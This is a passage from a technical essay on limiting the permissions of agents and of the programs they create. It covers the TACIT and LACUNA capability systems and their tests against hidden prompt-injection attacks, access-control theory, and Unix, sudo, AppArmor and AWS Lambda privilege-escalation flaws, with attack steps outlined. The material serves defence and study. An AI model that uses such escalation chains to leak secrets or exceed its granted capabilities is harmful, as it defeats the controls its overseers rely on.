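*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the first, TACIT. An agent submits Scala code, and the compiler checks it before it runs. To read files, the code must request a capability for a particular directory. The capability works only inside a marked block of code. If the code tries to return a function that would read a file after the block has ended, the compiler rejects it because the function's type shows that it retains the capability. TACIT also forbids language features that could hide a capability from the compiler, such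 as looking up procedures by name at run time. People review the available capabilities and tools before the agent starts.

TACIT can wrap secret data so that the agent's code may process it only with functions that have no capabilities. Such a function can shorten a secret document, for example, but can't print or send it, and the result stays wrapped. A separate, trusted language model can summarise wrapped documents without revealing them to the model that runs the agent.

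Odersky and colleagues tested this on a software project containing passwords and confidential documents. They paired 12 ordinary tasks with 10 attacks hidden in the material the agent read, and added 11 requests that tried to obtain secrets directly or by deception. With wrapping, neither of two models leaked a secret in any of its 131 trials. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11, 8 of them in response to the direct or deceptive requests. This test measured the kind of leak the wrapper is designed to prevent, so a more general test matters too. TACIT blocked all but one of the attacks in AgentDojo, an existing test set.

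Writing checked code did little harm to the agents' performance. On simulated customer-service tasks, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with TACIT than with ordinary tool calls. On a set of real software repairs, MiniMax M2.5's score fell slightly, from 43.3% to 41.7%.

The second system, *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), bases the permissions of model-written code on where that code will go in a program. A programmer writes a call such as `agent("read /etc/hosts using io")`, where `io` is a capability for reading files. When the program reaches the call, a language model writes code to replace it. The compiler checks this code as though the programmer had typed it there, so it can use only the variables, functions and capabilities available at that point. If the programmer hasn't made a network capability available, the compiler rejects code that tries to use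 one.

This is close to the compiler in the 2013 notes, which would reject a subprogram that needed more permissions than its client had. LACUNA sends the compiler's error messages back to the model so that it can try again, and a programmer can include instructions for requesting further permissions. None of the rejected code runs. In one example, the model's code would subtract 50 from a balance of 100 and then return the wrong type of result. The compiler rejects the whole piece, so the balance stays at 100.

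The model's code can make further `agent` calls, each of which creates a child. The child can use whatever is available where the call appears in the parent's code, including values the parent has just computed. It therefore can't reach a capability that was unavailable to its parent, but by default it may get far more than its task needs. Least privilege still requires someone to withhold unnecessary capabilities.

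LACUNA's performance results are weaker than TACIT's. On 392 customer-service tasks, the model deepseek-v4-flash solved 76.0% with LACUNA and 90.0% with ordinary tool calls. Zhao and colleagues describe these results as "on par", which is hard to accept for a gap of 14 points. A weaker model, gemini-3.1-flash-lite, solved 29.1% with LACUNA and 33.2% with ordinary tool calls. Part of the difficulty seems to be writing Scala that the compiler accepts, since it rejected 22.4% of deepseek-v4-flash's attempts on the retail tasks.

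If the model's code may start an external program, the Scala compiler can't check what that program does, a limit both systems share with Deno. TACIT restricts the code to a list of approved commands, and Odersky and colleagues recommend adding a sandbox where security is critical. LACUNA's recommended setting forbids starting external programs directly. Both groups also trust the Scala compiler, so an alteration to it like Thompson's could defeat either system without leaving a trace in the source code.

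## What access-control theory proves about capped creation

LACUNA lets model-written code use only the capabilities available where the call appears. Dennis and Van Horn's 1966 paper, *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations*, describes an operating system with a similar rule for whole programs. Each process, or running program, has a list of capabilities. When a process creates another, the child's list starts empty, and the parent can copy in capabilities only from its own list. The parent can also start and stop the child, inspect or change its state, and remove capabilities from the child's list.

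Starting with an empty list encourages least privilege, because the parent has to choose each permission the child gets. The rule also leads to a simple theorem. Write P₀ for the permissions of some first program, P₁ for those of its child, and so on down to Pₙ. If programs receive permissions only at creation, and each child gets only what its parent holds, then

Pₙ ⊆ … ⊆ P₁ ⊆ P₀

and no descendant can have a permission that the first program lacked. Naftaly Minsky devoted a 1978 paper to the general principle, under the name "principle of attenuation of privileges", and recent papers on AI agents prove similar theorems about credentials.

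The proof is easy because of the assumption that programs gain permissions only at creation. In most systems they can also gain them later. A worker program might start with access to one folder, and an hour later a program unrelated to the worker's parent might give it permission to send mail. A new program is also a new resource, so nobody previously held permission to control it. To find out what a program could eventually do, an analyst has to consider every sequence of creating and sharing that the system's rules allow.

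### The safety question

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, represented a system's permissions as a table. Each row belongs to a subject, which is anything that can hold permissions, such as a process. Each column belongs to a subject or an object, such as a file. The cell where they meet lists the subject's rights over that column's entry. A fixed set of commands can change the table. For example, one command might let a file's owner share it:

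if `own` is in (owner, file), then enter `read` into (friend, file)

Other commands can delete rights, or create and destroy subjects and objects.

The safety question is whether any sequence of commands could put a given right into a cell that doesn't already contain it. An administrator would usually want to know something more specific, such as whether a particular subject could ever obtain a particular right to a particular object. Harrison and colleagues advised removing trusted subjects from the table before asking. A file's owner can always share the file, so leaving the owner in would make the answer trivially "yes".

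They proved that the question is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every set of commands and every starting table. In the proof, the table imitates a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape:

1. Each square of the tape is a subject, and each subject owns the next one.
2. A subject's rights over itself record the symbol on its square. If the machine is currently at that square, they also record the machine's state.
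3. For each combination of state and symbol, a command tests for the corresponding rights and replaces them with the ones for the machine's next step.
4. When the machine moves past the last square it has used, a command creates a new subject to serve as the next square.

One right stands for the machine's final state. It appears in the table only if the machine reaches that state, and no algorithm can predict this for every Turing machine. Therefore, no algorithm can answer the safety question in every case.

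This proof relies on creation to supply the unlimited tape. Without commands that create things, safety is decidable, but Harrison and colleagues showed that deciding it can be as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory ("complete in polynomial space"), and probably takes exponential time in the worst case. They concluded that because every real computer limits how many objects it can hold, safety is decidable in principle, but not necessarily easy to decide.

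Safety is also decidable if each command performs only one step. But then no command can both create a file and record its owner, and Harrison and colleagues considered such systems too restricted to be interesting. Sandhu (1991) explained in *Expressive Power of the Schematic Protection Model* that safety remains undecidable even if commands never delete anything and test for at most two rights. It becomes decidable if these commands test for only one right, but most practical systems need commands with two or more conditions.

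### Types, tickets and create-rules

In 1988, Sandhu's *The Schematic Protection Model* proposed a more structured model in which safety questions can be answered for many useful policies. It built on Minsky's earlier work on how privileges move between subjects.

In this model every subject and object has a type, such as `planner` or `folder`, that never changes. Before the system starts, an administrator writes a scheme, a set of rules about types that nobody can alter afterwards. Each permission is a ticket, which is a capability for one operation. The ticket Y/x lets its holder perform operation x on Y. The holder of Y/xc, where c stands for "copy", may also be able to pass the ticket on.

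A can copy a ticket to B only if the ticket is copiable, there is a link from A to B, and the scheme allows subjects of A's type to give that kind of ticket to subjects of B's type. Certain tickets create links. For example, a scheme might provide a link from A to B whenever A holds a "grant" ticket for B. The scheme can also let every subject of some type obtain certain tickets on demand, without receiving them from anyone.

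The can-create relation lists which types of subject may create which types of subject or object. For each pair, a create-rule determines which tickets the parent and child receive at creation. These can only be tickets for the parent and child themselves. If a planner creates a worker, the create-rule might give the planner a grant ticket for the worker, but it can't give the worker a ticket for a folder. The worker has to get that afterwards, by copying or on demand.

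### What "attenuating" means

Sandhu's definition of an attenuating create-rule applies when a subject creates another of its own type, a. Write the rule as LEFT | RIGHT, where LEFT is the set of tickets that the parent receives and RIGHT is the set that the child receives. In this notation, self/x is a ticket for the parent and a/x is a ticket for the child. The rule is attenuating if both of these hold:

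1. RIGHT ⊆ LEFT
2. If a/x is in LEFT, then self/x is in LEFT too.

The same conditions apply to copiable tickets, with xc in place of x throughout.

Condition 1 is a small version of the privilege ceiling, because the parent must receive every ticket the child receives. Condition 2 prevents a less obvious way for the child to become more powerful than its parent. Suppose a planner gets a copiable grant ticket for its child but has none for itself. It can copy that ticket to a mail supervisor, which can then pass tickets to the child. The supervisor has no link to the planner, so the child can receive tickets that the planner can't. Condition 2 requires the planner to receive a copiable grant ticket for itself as well.

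Sandhu calls a scheme attenuating if every create-rule that lets a subject create another of its own type is attenuating. Create-rules between different types are unrestricted. A child of a different type may also be entitled to demand tickets that its parent can't demand. Sandhu gave the example of an ordinary user who creates a very powerful subject of type "system manager" for experiments in isolation from the rest of the system. An attenuating scheme can therefore violate the ordinary privilege ceiling. The theorem about such schemes shows that the consequences of creation can be computed, but it doesn't guarantee that children are weaker than their parents.

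### When safety is decidable

Draw each type as a point, with an arrow from a to b if subjects of type a can create entities of type b. A loop is an arrow from a type to itself. Sandhu proved that safety is decidable if the diagram has no cycles other than loops, and the create-rules for those loops are attenuating. The procedure is:

1. Ignore the loops. Let each subject create one child of every type that it may create, then let those children do the same, until nothing remains to create. This must stop because no line of descent can repeat a type.
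2. Let every subject whose type has a loop create one child of its own type.
3. Carry out the permitted demands and copies until further ones no longer change which tickets can pass between subjects.
4. Check whether the ticket in question can reach the subject in question.

These few children are enough, even though a real system could create thousands, because the scheme treats all children of the same type and parent alike, so one can represent the others. With a loop, the parent itself can represent its children, grandchildren and so on, because attenuation ensures that it already has the tickets it would need to act as both parent and child. Sandhu proved that for any sequence of operations in the real system, there is a corresponding sequence that starts from the enlarged system, creates nothing further, and allows at least as many kinds of ticket to pass between the corresponding subjects.

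The calculation's running time stays reasonable as the number of initial subjects grows, but it may grow exponentially with the number of subject types if most types can create most others.

The procedure gives a worst case because it assumes that all subjects cooperate to spread tickets as widely as possible. An analyst who trusts some subjects not to do this can edit the scheme to reflect that. In one of Sandhu's examples, a rule lets a department head give outsiders access to internal documents. An analyst who trusts the head not to do so can delete the rule and repeat the calculation. The model omits revocation, but Sandhu argued that this doesn't affect the worst case if someone can later restore whatever was revoked.

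Sandhu had been unable to construct a realistic scheme that couldn't be put into this form, and conjectured that most schemes of practical interest could be. The take-grant model, a well-known earlier model of how rights spread, has a create-rule that fails condition 2, but Sandhu made it fit by giving the initial subjects and the created subjects different types, which left the worst case unchanged.

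With longer cycles of creation, capping each child isn't enough to make the safety question decidable. Sandhu conjectured in 1988 that safety was undecidable in the general model, and by 1991 had reported a proof for schemes with arbitrary cycles of creation, which appeared in full in 1992. The result holds even if every creation is attenuating.

The rough reason is that a parent can no longer represent all its descendants of the same type. Suppose a planner creates a worker, which creates another planner. The new planner might hold a ticket for that worker that the original planner never received. Repeating the cycle can produce an unlimited chain of subjects, each connected to its neighbours, much like the tape in the 1976 proof.

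### Planners and workers

Consider a system in which planners can create workers, but workers and mail supervisors can't create anything. A planner has a copiable ticket to read a project folder, and a mail supervisor has a copiable ticket to send through a mail gateway. The scheme lets planners copy folder tickets to workers, but lets supervisors copy mail tickets only to other supervisors. No type can demand a mail ticket. For simplicity, assume that every subject has a link to every other. Can a worker ever send mail?

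Sandhu's procedure finishes quickly here. The planner creates one worker and copies the folder ticket to it. No permitted operation can give that worker a mail ticket, so no worker the planner could ever create can get one. If the administrator lets supervisors copy mail tickets to planners, and lets planners copy them to workers, the procedure ends with the worker holding a mail ticket, which shows that a worker can get one under those rules.

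The theorem that applies depends on who can create whom:

| Creation allowed | Cycles | What the theory proves |
|---|---|---|
| Planners create workers | None | Safety is decidable |
| Planners create planners and workers, and workers create workers | Loops only | Safety is decidable if the create-rules for both loops are attenuating |
| Planners create workers, and workers create planners | Planner to worker to planner | No algorithm works for all schemes with such cycles, even if every creation is attenuating |

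If workers can create planners, step 1 of the procedure never ends, but it is still easy to show that no planner or worker can send mail, however long the chain of them grows. Only supervisors start with mail tickets, no other type can demand one, and the scheme never lets a supervisor copy one to a planner or worker. Creation can't introduce a mail ticket either, because create-rules cover only tickets for the parent and child.

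A system can be provably safe even if safety is undecidable for the class it belongs to. Harrison and colleagues compared this to the grammars of programming languages. No algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, but people can write a particular grammar and prove that it isn't. Miller and Shapiro complained that readers often take the 1976 result to mean that safety is never decidable. They thought it showed only that designing rules that make safety undecidable is "depressingly easy", and they cited three protection systems for which researchers had proved safety decidable.

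Harrison and colleagues also showed that a single fixed set of commands can be undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer for all its starting tables. In practice, an administrator with such a system can't buy or write a checker that is always correct. The alternative is a cautious checker that returns "no" when it can prove that a permission will never spread, and "maybe" otherwise. A "no" is reliable, but the checker will sometimes return "maybe" for a safe system.

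Another option is to limit the number of generations. If planners and workers can alternate for only four generations, the administrator can give each generation its own type:

planner-1 → worker-2 → planner-3 → worker-4

No type appears twice, so the diagram has no cycles and Sandhu's theorem applies. Some AI agent products limit how deeply agents can create other agents, which breaks a cycle like this one in the same way if the rest of the system fits the model. The limit makes it possible to determine whether the system is safe, but the system may still be unsafe. If the scheme lets planners and workers pass on mail tickets, a ticket can reach a worker in fewer than four generations.

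### Why some children should exceed the ceiling

A strict ceiling would prevent some useful arrangements, including the password program and the compiler that records statistics. Two families of capability-based operating systems allowed controlled exceptions of this kind.

Hydra, which Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1970s, made amplification part of calling a procedure. Each call gave the procedure a new environment containing capabilities from the caller and others stored with the procedure. A procedure could also have a template that increased the rights on a capability the caller supplied.

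Suppose Hydra stores a shared calendar as an object. A user has a capability that allows calls to the calendar's procedures but not direct access to its data. The user passes that capability to a procedure that adds an appointment. The procedure's template checks that the capability is for a calendar and includes the required right. Inside the procedure's environment, the capability then also allows reading and writing the data, but the user's own capability doesn't change. Whoever controls the calendar type decides which procedures get such templates. If anyone could make one, a user could write a procedure that amplified the capability and copied the whole calendar.

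KeyKOS, the system sold by the company on Hardy's byline, and its successor EROS used factories, which EROS called constructors. A factory is a program that creates other programs on request:

1. A builder supplies the factory with code and any capabilities that the new programs will need.
2. The builder seals the factory, so that nobody can add more capabilities.
3. A requester asks the factory for a new program and can supply capabilities of its own.
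4. The factory creates the program with the builder's capabilities and the requester gets a way to call it.

In Hardy's example, Tymshare could build a factory for compilers and give it a capability to write to the statistics file. Each customer would get a new compiler that could record statistics, even though the customer couldn't write to that file directly.

The requester must not get the control over the child that a parent has in Dennis and Van Horn's design. A customer who could inspect the compiler's state could take its capability for the statistics file and use it for something else. Factories therefore separate the program that requests a child from the one that sets the child's initial permissions and can inspect its state.

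The requester also needs protection from the builder. A compiler that can write to the statistics file could copy a customer's confidential source code into it. KeyKOS factories kept track of "holes", capabilities through which a new program might send information out. A customer could check whether a factory had any holes they were unwilling to accept, without seeing the builder's code. The statistics file would count as a hole, so a customer with confidential source code could refuse to use that compiler.

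### Who can supply the extra permission

Capability systems have a more general creation rule, which allows factories. In Miller and Shapiro's model, a program called a loader creates each new program from code and a complete list of the new program's initial capabilities. The loader's caller can list only capabilities it already has. A factory can be an ordinary program, with no special power to create permissions, that holds the builder's capabilities, adds the requester's and calls the loader.

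Miller and Shapiro summarise the consequence as "only connectivity begets connectivity", meaning that all access comes from earlier access. For a factory, the rule is

P(child) ⊆ P(requester) ∪ P(builder)

where P(builder) contains the permissions that the builder held when stocking the factory. The child may have permissions that the requester lacks, but any extra permission must come from someone who holds it. (A program can still have permissions for things it creates itself, such as a new file, since nobody could have held those earlier.)

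This refined rule limits a whole group of programs even if a child has more permissions than the program that requested it. Suppose the programs in a group can communicate only with each other, and none of them can send mail. No matter how many children and factories they create, none will gain permission to send mail, because no program in the group can supply it. An auditor can check this by tracing which programs can reach which others, which is much easier than following every possible sequence of operations.

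However, if someone in the group can send mail, the refined rule may permit what the ordinary ceiling was meant to prevent. In the earlier project folder example, a mail administrator could build a factory whose children can send mail to any address, and the parent could use one of them to mail the folder out. The refined rule allows this because the extra permission comes from the administrator, who holds it.

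The Tymshare compiler satisfied the rule too, assuming the staff who granted the licence could write to the company's directory themselves. The rule identifies who has to limit the extra permission. In the mail example, that is the administrator, who could build a factory whose children send only fixed messages.

Miller and Shapiro complained that formal research on security had for thirty years overlooked programs that enforce such restrictions. Sandhu's model is a partial exception because an analyst can write assumptions about trusted subjects into the scheme. But those assumptions concern which types of ticket one type of subject will pass to another. They can't express that a program will send only the sentence "the summary is ready", so somebody still has to check the program's code.

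## Unix: programs that start with more privilege than their caller

Unix is the family of operating systems that includes Linux, OpenBSD and macOS. Since the 1970s, Unix systems have included programs that any user can start but that run with another user's permissions. That other user is usually root, the administrator account, which is exempt from most of the system's access rules.

### The set-user-ID bit

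A child process on Unix normally gets the same permissions as its parent. To start a program, the parent typically copies itself, and the copy then calls `execve`, a system call that replaces the program running in a process with one from a file. The process keeps its user ID, a number the kernel (the core of the operating system) uses to determine whose permissions to apply.

The set-user-ID bit is a mark on a program's file that changes this. As *SUID-less NixOS / NoNewPrivileges* explains, a program with this mark runs as the user who owns the file, regardless of who started it. On Unix, the password-changing program is called `passwd`, and it works like this:

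1. Alice types `passwd`, and her shell starts the program.
2. The kernel finds the set-user-ID bit on the file and sees that root owns it, so it runs the program with root's permissions. It also records that Alice started it.
3. `passwd` looks up that record, asks for Alice's current password and changes her entry in the password file.

Alice makes the request and the file's owner supplies the permission. Only the code of `passwd` limits what she can do with it. The task needs permission to edit the password file, but the program gets far more:

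P(passwd) = P(root)

A mistake anywhere in the program could therefore give Alice control of the whole machine.

The kernel keeps three user IDs for each process. The real ID shows who started the program, the effective ID determines most of what it may do now, and the saved ID is one it can switch back to. When Alice runs `passwd`, the real ID is hers and the other two are root's. As a precaution, such a program can switch its effective ID to Alice's before opening a file for her, much as Tymshare's compiler could switch between its own authority and its user's.

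### What the caller still controls

`execve` replaces the program a process is running but leaves much of the process as the caller set it up. So when Alice runs `passwd`, it starts with root's permissions in a process that she arranged.

Alice chooses the arguments, the text after the command's name. She can type `passwd bob`, and only a check inside `passwd` stops her from changing Bob's password. Tymshare's compiler lacked such a check, and a customer exploited this by giving it the name of the billing file.

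She also controls the environment, a list of named text values that a process passes to its children. The `PATH` variable lists the directories to search for programs. If a privileged program starts `mail` without giving its full location, Alice can set `PATH` so that her own `mail` runs instead. Variables whose names begin with `LD_` affect the loader, which attaches shared libraries of code to a program as it starts. Some could make the loader attach a library that Alice wrote, so it handles these variables differently for set-user-ID programs, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *No New Privileges Flag*.

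The new program also inherits open files, including the one that receives its output. If the kernel decides whether to accept data by checking the program that writes it, Alice can open the file herself and have a privileged program do the writing. *CrackArmor* (2026), an advisory from the security company Qualys, lists Linux flaws from 2012, 2013 and 2025 that attackers could exploit this way.

Finally, Alice can set limits on resources such as file size. If `passwd` reached a size limit while rewriting the password file, it could leave the file incomplete, so a careful program writes a full copy before replacing the original. Before Linux 3.1, a root program's attempt to switch to Alice's user ID could also fail if she had reached her process limit, and programs that didn't check for this kept running as root. Linux now lets the switch succeed and makes the next `execve` fail instead.

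The kernel blocks some other kinds of interference. For example, it doesn't let ordinary users call `chroot`, which makes a process treat a chosen directory as the top of the file system. They could use it to show a privileged program a false password file. The Linux kernel documentation calls this rule, the special treatment of `LD_` variables and a similar precaution for debugging tools "ad-hoc fixes".

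### Two sudo flaws from 2025

Sudo lets a user run a command as another user, usually root, if the `sudoers` file allows it. Sudo is a set-user-ID program owned by root, so it already has root's permissions while it decides whether the user may use them.

In June 2025, sudo's maintainer, Todd Miller, announced a flaw that let users run any command as root, even if `sudoers` didn't list it. In *CVE-2025-32463*, he traced the flaw to an option for running a command with a directory of the user's choice as the top of the file system. Sudo was supposed to allow this only if `sudoers` did. But from version 1.9.14, sudo switched to the user's directory to look up file paths while it was still evaluating the rules. A configuration file in that directory could make sudo load a library the attacker had written, and the library's code then ran as root.

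The kernel denies `chroot` to ordinary users to prevent this sort of deception. Sudo had permission to call it, and did so for the user before checking that the user was allowed to use it.

Version 1.9.17p1 restored the earlier behaviour. Miller also marked the option for removal, because supporting it was error-prone and few people seemed to use it. People who never used the option had still been exposed, because an attacker can pass sudo any option. Attackers reportedly exploited the flaw, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Active Exploitation of CVE-2025-32463 in the Sudo Command-line Utility*.

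The same release fixed a second flaw, which FreeBSD's list of vulnerabilities also describes. A `sudoers` file can contain rules for several machines, and sudo has an option for naming one of them. Sudo accepted that option even when running a command, so a user allowed to run commands as root on another machine might be able to do so on this one.

Sudo is a hard case for the set-user-ID design because it has many more options than `passwd` and must interpret a complicated set of rules. Although sudo is old and closely studied, its developers still introduced a serious flaw by changing when it looked up a path.

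### The sendmail flaw of 2000

Taking some permissions away from a privileged child seems an obvious precaution. In 2000, it gave ordinary Linux users a way to become root.

Sendmail, which delivers email, ran as a set-user-ID root program. When it no longer needed root's permissions, it was meant to give them up permanently by switching to the caller's user ID. Linux had by then divided root's power into separate permissions called capabilities. (These are not capabilities in Hardy's sense, because they don't refer to any particular resource.) One of them, `CAP_SETUID`, lets a process change its user IDs freely.

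In Linux kernels up to 2.2.15, ordinary users could prevent the programs they started from receiving chosen capabilities. This affected set-user-ID programs too, so a user could make sendmail run as root but without `CAP_SETUID`.

The security advisory from Sendmail (2000) explains why this was dangerous. Under the POSIX standard for Unix-like systems, the `setuid` call changes all three user IDs if the process has the necessary privilege. Without that privilege, it can change only the effective ID, and only to match the real or saved ID. If Alice's ID is 1001 and root's is 0, the results are:

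| Stage | Real ID | Effective ID | Saved ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice starts sendmail | 1001 | 0 | 0 |
| Sendmail switches to Alice with `CAP_SETUID` | 1001 | 1001 | 1001 |
| Sendmail switches to Alice without `CAP_SETUID` | 1001 | 1001 | 0 |

The call returns success in both of the last two rows, but in the last one the process can still switch back to root because its saved ID is 0. If Alice can influence what sendmail does next, she may be able to make it act as root.

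Sendmail 8.10.2 tested for this by trying to become root again after giving up root, and it refused to continue if the attempt succeeded. Sendmail's developers still told users to upgrade to Linux 2.2.16, because any set-user-ID root program that tried to give up its privileges could have the same problem. The kernel fix stopped ordinary users from removing capabilities from these programs.

Leaving aside other details, the restricted program held

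P(sendmail) = P(root) \ {change user ID}

which means everything root may do except change user IDs. This is a smaller set than P(root), but it is still much larger than P(Alice), and the missing permission was the one sendmail needed to get rid of the others.

This harm came from a partial cap that let a less privileged parent choose which permissions to remove from a more privileged child. Under a strict privilege ceiling, sendmail would have started with only Alice's permissions. It might then have failed to deliver her mail, but it would have had no root identity to keep.

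### `no_new_privs` and seccomp

Linux 3.5 introduced a flag called `no_new_privs` that applies a ceiling when a process calls `execve`. Any process can set the flag on itself. Its children inherit it, it stays in force when they start other programs, and nothing can unset it. With the flag set, `execve` can't give a process permission to do anything it couldn't have done without the call:

P(after execve) ⊆ P(before execve)

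If Alice's shell has the flag, she can still start `passwd`, but it runs as Alice and fails when it tries to edit the password file.

One of the flag's main uses is to make seccomp safe. Seccomp lets a process install a filter that checks each system call before the kernel carries it out. The filter can, for example, allow the call, return an error or end the process. Children inherit the filter, and it stays in place across `execve`, so a program can't escape it by starting another.

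That persistence could recreate the sendmail flaw. The Linux man-pages' *seccomp(2)* gives the example of a malicious filter that makes `setuid` report success without changing the user ID. A set-user-ID program running under this filter would still have root privileges after its call to drop them appeared to succeed.

An unprivileged process must therefore set `no_new_privs` before installing a filter, or the kernel returns an error. Once it has set the flag, it can't start a program with extra permissions and use the filter to deceive that program. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, the rule ensures that filters can't be applied to children with more privilege than the process that installed them. A process with `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`, a broad administrative capability, can install a filter without the flag.

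The flag controls only what happens at `execve`, so a process that already has permission to change its user ID can still do so, and a process can still receive open files from other programs. The Linux kernel documentation warns that the flag can interfere with Linux security modules, the parts of the kernel that enforce extra restrictions on programs. When the flag is on, a module won't loosen its restrictions at `execve`, but it might not tighten them either. If a program that launches services sets the flag too early, those services could run with fewer restrictions than the administrator intended.

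### The sendmail problem returns in 2026

AppArmor, a security module that Ubuntu, Debian and SUSE enable by default, restricts programs according to profiles. Only administrators are supposed to change these profiles, but in March 2026 Qualys disclosed a way for ordinary users to do it.

Any user could open AppArmor's control files for writing. The kernel checked for administrator permission only when data was written, and it checked the program doing the writing. A user could therefore open a control file and run `su`, a set-user-ID program for switching users, with its output directed to that file. By controlling what `su` wrote, the user could make it a confused deputy that loaded, replaced or removed AppArmor profiles.

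Qualys then used a new profile to recreate the sendmail problem in sudo:

1. The profile took away sudo's permission to change user IDs.
2. Sudo ran into an error, which it tried to report to the administrator by email.
3. Before starting the mail program, sudo tried to give up root and failed.
4. Sudo ignored the failure and started the mail program as root, with the user's environment.

If the mail program was Postfix, the attacker could set a variable in that environment to make Postfix use the attacker's configuration, and could then run commands as root. The attack also used an inherited open file to control `su` and an imposed restriction to defeat sudo.

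The sudo attack also required Postfix or a similar mail program, which Ubuntu doesn't install by default. Sudo's weakness was harmless in normal use because its attempt to give up root would ordinarily succeed. Qualys also found two flaws in AppArmor's kernel code that gave attackers root without using sudo's mail feature, so fixing sudo alone would not have been enough.

The sudo fix stops the program if it fails to give up root. An AI tool from ZeroPath had already found this flaw independently, and the fix was in sudo's source code by November 2025. Ubuntu's *CrackArmor* (2026) announced updates to Ubuntu's versions of sudo, `su` and the kernel the following March. Ubuntu treats the `su` change as a mitigation and recommends also installing the kernel updates, which correct the permission check itself.

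### OpenBSD's `pledge`

OpenBSD, a security-focused version of Unix, made a different choice about which restrictions should survive `execve`. Its `pledge` system call divides the system's operations into about three dozen groups. A program names the groups it will need from then on, and the kernel usually kills it if it tries to use any others. For example, a program that has finished opening its files might pledge to do only basic input and output. Later calls can shorten this list but not extend it.

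A pledged program needs the `exec` promise to start other programs. According to an earlier OpenBSD manual, the new program started without any pledge. De Raadt (2017) added optional execution promises, which let the parent specify the new program's promises. If the parent doesn't specify them, the new program still starts unpledged and "hopefully makes a new pledge soon", according to OpenBSD's current manual, *pledge(2)*.

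This default makes sense because a program's developers usually write its pledge to match their own code, and they may know little about the programs it starts. For example, a mail reader's developers can't predict everything the user's favourite text editor will need. If the editor had to run under their pledge and they had left out something it needs, the kernel would kill the editor while the user was writing a message. The editor's own developers are better placed to write its pledge.

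An attacker who takes over a pledged program with the `exec` promise can start an unpledged one. The user's ordinary file permissions still limit the new program. Deno's subprocesses have the same weakness. Developers of pledged programs can avoid it by leaving out `exec` or by setting execution promises.

People use seccomp filters to contain code they don't trust, so the filters have to carry over to any program that code starts. Otherwise, a hostile program could escape its filter by starting another program. But a filter suited to the parent may stop a legitimate child from working.

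| What the parent has set | An ordinary program it starts | A set-user-ID program it starts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Runs with the caller's permissions | Runs with the file owner's permissions |
| Linux `no_new_privs` | Runs with no more permissions than before | Runs without the owner's permissions |
| Linux `no_new_privs` and a seccomp filter | Runs under the same filter | Runs under the filter, without the owner's permissions |
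| OpenBSD `pledge` with `exec` only | Starts unpledged | Starts unpledged, with the file owner's permissions |
| OpenBSD `pledge` with `exec` and execution promises | Starts with those promises | Does not start |

The rule in the last row prevents a repeat of the sendmail flaw, because a parent can't use execution promises to restrict a set-user-ID program. Killing a program that breaks its pledge also helps, because it can't continue after a failed call.

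OpenBSD has an `error` promise that makes forbidden calls fail without killing the program. De Raadt ruled out applying it to set-user-ID programs, which might ignore the failures and continue in an inconsistent state. `error` is useful when an ordinary child requests permissions its parent has denied. If the mail reader denies the editor network access but the editor's own pledge includes it, `error` makes the kernel ignore the additional request and report success, so the editor can keep running within the mail reader's limit.

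### Replacing set-user-ID tools

Some Linux developers now want to remove the set-user-ID mechanism altogether. The best-known replacement for sudo is `run0`, which arrived with version 256 of systemd, according to ArchWiki's *systemd/run0*. Systemd is the software that starts and supervises services on many Linux systems. When a user types `run0` before a command, systemd's service manager, which already runs as root, starts the command if a separate service called polkit allows it. Polkit can prompt for a password.

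According to Debian's manual, `run0` starts a command in a new, isolated service, and the command inherits no security credentials from the caller. It also gets its own terminal. The command may still have far more permission than the user, so `run0` breaks a strict ceiling as sudo does. It improves on sudo by having the user send a request to an existing service instead of setting up the process in which the privileged program will run. Open files, resource limits and filters from the user's process don't carry over automatically.

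In *Replace sudo with doas / run0 / privleap*, a discussion on the forum of the security-focused Linux distribution Whonix, one contributor criticized `run0` for still letting users pass it any environment variables they like. The contributor thought this wasn't a vulnerability, but only because `run0` can't be set up to run a command without a password. They preferred `doas`, a simpler alternative to sudo, partly because it would probably be easier to audit.

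A March 2026 addition to that post reports that ordinary users can't use `run0` by default on Whonix and the related distribution Kicksecure, because polkit's password prompt relies on a set-user-ID helper that these distributions lock. `run0` doesn't need the set-user-ID bit itself, but in that setup it depends on a program that does.

openSUSE's *File README of Package enable-no_new_privs* describes a package that goes further by turning on `no_new_privs` for the whole system, and warns that no set-user-ID program will work afterwards. `run0` replaces `su` and `sudo`, and systemd's timers replace the scheduler `cron`. In *Making NoNewPrivs the default*, a talk scheduled for October, Kukuk (2026) reported that this already works without problems for many uses, though some cases remain unsolved. Kukuk's talk the year before was about accessing protected password records through a service,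 the kind of change a replacement for `passwd` needs.

Ubuntu made a more modest change in version 25.10, when its default became sudo-rs, a rewrite of sudo in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors. Rust alone would not have prevented the 2025 flaws, which were mistakes about when to trust a user's directory and when to accept an option. Ubuntu explained that the 2026 flaw did not affect sudo-rs because its developers had chosen to leave out email notifications. Leaving out the little-used directory option would also have helped.

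Even setting `no_new_privs` on every process doesn't limit what a program can get from services that are already running. The service manager can start a root command for a user without `execve` granting new privileges, because the manager already runs as root.

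## Cloud services that build and deploy on a user's behalf

Cloud providers run customers' programs much as systemd's service manager runs a root command. A customer of Amazon Web Services (AWS) or Google Cloud sends a request to a service, which starts the program on one of the provider's machines. The program isn't a copy of anything the customer was running, so it doesn't inherit permissions as a Unix child process does, and it may keep running long after the customer has signed out. It therefore needs its own identity, which someone has to choose.

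### Passing a role to an AWS service

On AWS the identity is usually a role, which has permissions but doesn't belong to any one person. One policy lists what the role may do, and a separate trust policy lists who or what may use it, such as AWS's service for renting virtual machines. A program running under the role receives temporary credentials, and AWS treats any request made with them as coming from the role.

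The security firm SRA describes how a user can exploit this with Lambda, an AWS service that runs short programs called functions. Suppose an attacker controls Role A, which may create functions, invoke them and pass roles to them. The same account contains Role B, which has administrator permissions. The attack goes like this:

1. The attacker writes code that, for example, gives the attacker an administrator policy.
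2. Using Role A, the attacker asks Lambda to create a function from this code and names Role B as the function's role.
3. The attacker invokes the function.
4. Lambda runs the code with Role B's permissions.

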